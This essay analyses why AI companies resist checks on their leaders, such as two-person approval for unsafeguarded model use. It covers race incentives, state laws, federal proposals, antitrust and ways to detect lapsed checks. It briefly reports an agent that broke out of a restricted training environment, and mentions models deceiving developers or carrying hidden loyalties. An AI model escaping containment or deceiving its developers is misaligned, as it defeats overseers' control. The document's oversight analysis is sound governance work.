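A chief executive who accepts that a check would cause only a small delay can still refuse it because rivals have not adopted it. The delay would not change the companies' order in the race if all of them shared it, but a delay at only one company helps the others.

### The incentive to refuse

Suppose A and B, the two evenly matched companies in the main example, are each considering a two-person rule. The rule delays a company by two days a year and lowers the chance of serious misuse by its leader from 3% to 2%. The table shows A's chance of being ahead and the chance of misuse by the winning company's leader.

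| | B adopts the rule | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the rule** | A ahead 50%, misuse 2% | A ahead 49.4%, misuse 2.5% |
| **A refuses** | A ahead 50.6%, misuse 2.5% | A ahead 50%, misuse 3% |

Whatever B does, A gains about half a percentage point by refusing the rule, and B is in the same position. If both care only about winning, both refuse. They are then as evenly matched as if both had adopted the rule, but misuse is more likely. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) describes the wider competition between AI companies as a possible "race to the bottom" on safety for the same reason.

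A company that also cares about misuse should adopt this rule even if its rival does not, provided it thinks misuse is more than about 1.1 times as bad as losing. This threshold is twice the earlier 0.56 because the table leaves out misuse by the loser. Below 1.1, the company would want the rule only if its rival had to follow it too. With an approver on call, the threshold falls to about 0.07, so a company with a fast check has much less need to wait for its rivals to adopt the rule.

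### Leaders who do not want to slow down

A common rule helps A and B only if both want it. Holden Karnofsky argued in his 80,000 Hours interview that many AI developers do not want to slow down at all, so the problem is not only coordination. The same may be true of checks on leaders. A chief executive who wants to use a model in private, or who thinks misuse is too unlikely to guard against, will refuse a second-signature requirement even if every rival has accepted one. A board, a large customer or a legislature then has to impose the requirement.

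Since that interview, Altman and Musk have backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, which suggests more leaders would now accept a common limit on pace. But a leader who sincerely wants the industry to slow down may still object to anyone reading their logs.

Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. If a two-person rule attracted enough good researchers to speed up Anthropic's work by a little over half a percent, that would make up for the two days lost to the rule.

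The evidence for this effect is Amodei's own account, and a rival may show interest in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

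### What happened to voluntary commitments

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In the new policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace.

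Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" also cite the decision in their case against the company, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

The change shows that a company can abandon a promise that would slow it down when its rivals have not made the same one. It is weaker evidence about checks that cause little delay, because a pause could take months while a two-person rule might take two days a year.

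Companies have also held back when no promise required it. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in November. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent broke out of a restricted training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But the companies' leaders supported both decisions, so neither shows whether a company under pressure would keep a rule its leader disliked.

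A promise can also last because its terms are vague. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, commits the company to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. OpenAI can decide for itself whether a rival fits that description. A promise that two people will approve every use of a model without safeguards is better because staff can tell when the company has broken it.

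#### A study of four companies

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examined whether competition weakens ethics oversight at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. "Ethics suppression" means that a company keeps its review bodies but they lose influence over decisions. Frimpong read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work, and sorted the evidence under five headings: what ethics bodies existed, what authority they had, how strong the competitive pressure was, whether staff could escalate a concern, and what happened to the bodies' influence.

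All four companies had visible ethics structures. Frimpong found that these were often only advisory and that faster competition left less time for review. At Google, responsibility was spread across engineering, legal, policy and research teams, which made disputes harder to resolve. Microsoft had the most established system and the least visible conflict, but Frimpong concluded that it was exposed to the same competitive pressure.

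The study cannot show that competition caused the weakness, because Frimpong chose companies that faced both strong competition and a public controversy over ethics or governance, and did not compare them with companies under less pressure. One person coded all the evidence, using only public documents, so a reviewer who quietly stopped a bad project would be missing from it. The study also covers ethics oversight in general rather than checks on leaders. A director can still use its distinction between having a review body and letting that body change a decision, by asking for the last decision that a check changed.

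### What three state laws require

A law that covers every large American developer doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The table sorts the three laws' main provisions by whether they could restrain or expose a company's leader.

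| Provision | State | What it means for a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for employees who report dangers | California | Can expose a leader, because the company may not punish the employee |
| Reports of serious safety incidents | California, within 15 days; New York, within 72 hours | Exposes a leader only if the misuse also counts as a safety incident |
| Annual independent audits | Illinois, from 2028 | Can expose a leader who breaks a rule that the auditors examine |
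| Published safety framework | California and New York | Mostly concerns models, but can include rules for leaders |
| Published reports on each model's abilities and risks | California and New York | Concerns only models |

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits as the first any state has required of large frontier developers.

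California's protection for employees is the most useful of these provisions for checking a leader, but it is narrow. As signed in 2025, SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law or a danger of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

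SB 53 may therefore not protect an engineer who learns that the chief executive is using a model to spy on directors, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a crime. The spying would not count as a safety incident under SB 53, because the law's list covers events such as a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

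The state laws may not last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override them for three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's plan to write all three into federal law and then prevent states from adding more. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". A board that relies on California's protection for staff can copy it into the company's employment contracts, so that employees keep it if Congress overrides the state law.

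### What Amodei, Altman and Brockman propose

In November 2026, Amodei outlined federal legislation for frontier companies. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each limit is raised. Most of these measures restrict the pace of development.

| Proposal | Does it limit pace? | Does it restrain or expose a leader? |
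|---|---|---|
| Amodei: risk assessment before training or internal use of a new model | Slightly | Partly, since it creates a record that the model exists |
| Amodei: testing by government or licensed outsiders | Possibly | Only if they look for hidden loyalties or tampering |
| Amodei: outside evaluators working inside the company | Hardly | Yes, if they can see how leaders use models |
| Amodei: government power to block risky training, internal use or release | Yes | Yes, when a leader's decision endangers the public |
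| Amodei: a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Yes | No |
| Altman and Brockman: shared limits on capability | Yes | No |

A limit on pace, such as the waiting period, may do little to prevent misuse. While a company waited, its chief executive could still use the new model to search staff messages or plan a campaign against a director.

Embedded evaluators would do more. Lifland quotes Amodei's plan to give them roughly the same access as employees, so they can verify that safety practices "operate as described". An evaluator who can compare the access log with the list of approvals could discover that the chief executive has skipped the two-person rule. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei says a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry.

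The evaluators would be a weaker check if the leader could choose them. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals address this problem for outside auditors. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that each company would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient ones. Similar rules for embedded evaluators would make it harder for a leader to replace one who asked about the leader's own sessions.

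Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Competition can limit how powerful each company becomes, but it does not stop a leader from misusing a model inside their own company.

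### Objections to common rules

#### Regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies want rules that keep competitors out. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggests this motive. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), Carney argues that the companies don't need to capture the rules, because they wrote them.

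How much a rule disadvantages a company depends on how much money and staff time it takes and which companies it covers. A new company could struggle to pay for compulsory audits, but requiring a second signature on 60 requests a year takes only about 30 hours of staff time. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does not burden a start-up.

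If chief executives help to write the law, they may favour limits on models over limits on themselves. The proposals by Amodei, Altman and Brockman fit that pattern, but so would proposals from people who simply think AI is more dangerous than its owners. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. An official who agrees could start with the provisions the companies left out, such as protection for employees who report misuse by an executive.

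Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks also says companies do not need the government's permission to slow down. A company that takes a long pause alone would still be at a disadvantage to its rivals. His point is a much better reply to a leader who will not accept a two-day check until Congress acts.

#### Antitrust

Companies that agree on common rules without a law may face antitrust claims. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Felstead had warned a year earlier that even unfounded fears of such a case could deter companies from cooperating on safety.

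The antitrust risk is greatest for agreements that resemble ordinary cartel behaviour, such as restricting output or sharing sensitive commercial information. An agreement to delay new models looks like a restriction on output. It should be easier to defend an agreement that two people must approve any use of a model without safeguards, because this limits neither what a company sells nor what it charges. A company can also avoid needing an agreement by adopting the rule on its own and publishing it for others to copy.

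Felstead proposes legal safe harbours and official guidance for safety cooperation. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. A chief executive who cites antitrust law as a reason not to adopt a check should be able to name the agreement with a competitor that the check would require.

#### Chinese developers

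American laws do not bind Chinese developers, so if every American company adopted the two-person rule, their order would stay the same but each would lose two days to China. In the earlier example, the United States ends up between 90 and 270 days ahead, so two days do not change who leads. They would matter if the two countries were nearly level.

Lifland raises a stronger version of the objection against Amodei's plan to slow down. He thinks that making the risks of AI very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. A check on leaders doesn't require one, because it can start preventing misuse on the day a company adopts it.

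According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies on China that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills to hold China back, including one on chip security. An official worried about losing two days to a rule for leaders could pair the rule with tighter export controls. If the controls delayed Chinese developers by a week, America would still gain five days overall.

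### Making a check hard to remove

A single company can do a good deal to keep a check in place without a law or an agreement. Its directors can require a board vote and notice to staff for any change to the check. They can also make sure that people outside the company would notice if the check were removed, and that the company would lose something by removing it.

Publishing the check is the simplest step. In California a company can go further by putting it in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. They must also publish any important change, with their reasons, within 30 days. A leader who wanted to drop a two-person rule would have to break the law or explain the decision in public. The framework deals with catastrophic risk, so the rule must relate to that,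 as controls on who can alter or copy a powerful model do.

A million dollars is a small sum to a frontier company, so contracts can add a larger cost. A contract with a customer could contain four promises:

- Nobody can retrain or alter the model that the customer uses without a second person's approval.
- The company will tell the customer within ten days if it suspends or removes that rule.
- An auditor whom the customer accepts can inspect the approvals once a year.
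- The customer can leave without paying a penalty if the company breaks any of these promises.

A leader might persuade one customer to give up these rights, but would find it much harder to persuade 500. The notice matters more than the money because it alerts people whom the leader does not control, whereas the company, not the leader, pays any damages.

A government can ask for the same terms. In his memo on military AI, Hegseth tells the Pentagon to avoid models with usage policies that limit lawful work, but a rule about who can alter a model doesn't limit how the military uses it. Generals have a good reason to want such a rule, since a hidden loyalty to a company's founder could affect their systems. A government contract is a poor safeguard if the officials who enforce it are part of the leader's scheme, so the company should also have private customers with the same rights.

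Listed companies can also describe the check in their filings to investors. If the description is false, investors who lose money can sue, and the executives who signed the filing may be personally liable.

All this also makes a bad check harder to remove. A company can reduce this problem by committing to the rule's purpose while leaving the details flexible. For example, it could promise that someone independent of the requester will approve each use, without naming a committee or a software system. It could also limit the handicap by requiring the board to redesign the procedure if the measured delay exceeds five days in a year. In the main example, a five-day delay would lower the company's chance of being ahead by 1.4 percentage points.

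### How to tell that a check has lapsed

A company can keep a check in its rules long after people have stopped following it. The best way to find out is to compare two records that different people keep. If the computer system shows that staff opened the model without safeguards 75 times, but the approvers recorded only 60 requests, at least 15 of those uses bypassed the check. This comparison is reliable only if the leader cannot edit either record.

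Counting refusals is less reliable, because if an approver refuses nothing in a year, they may be approving everything unread, or staff may have learned not to make improper requests. Very fast approvals are ambiguous for the same reason. If the average wait falls from four hours to 20 seconds, a director should check whether approvers still ask questions and write down their reasons.

An independent director can test the approver with fake requests that the approver ought to refuse. An approver who lets through half of all improper requests has only about a 3% chance of refusing five fake ones in a row, so five refusals are good evidence that the approver is paying attention. Some of the requests should appear to come from the chief executive, because an approver who refuses an engineer may still give in to the boss.

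Other signs are easier to see from outside. A reviewer's job may stay vacant for months, the leader may start choosing the reviewers, or emergency waivers may become routine. Every quarter, directors can ask for the number of uses, approvals, refusals and waivers and share the totals with staff, who are likely to know if the figures are wrong. If the totals stop arriving, a director should ask to see the access log that week.
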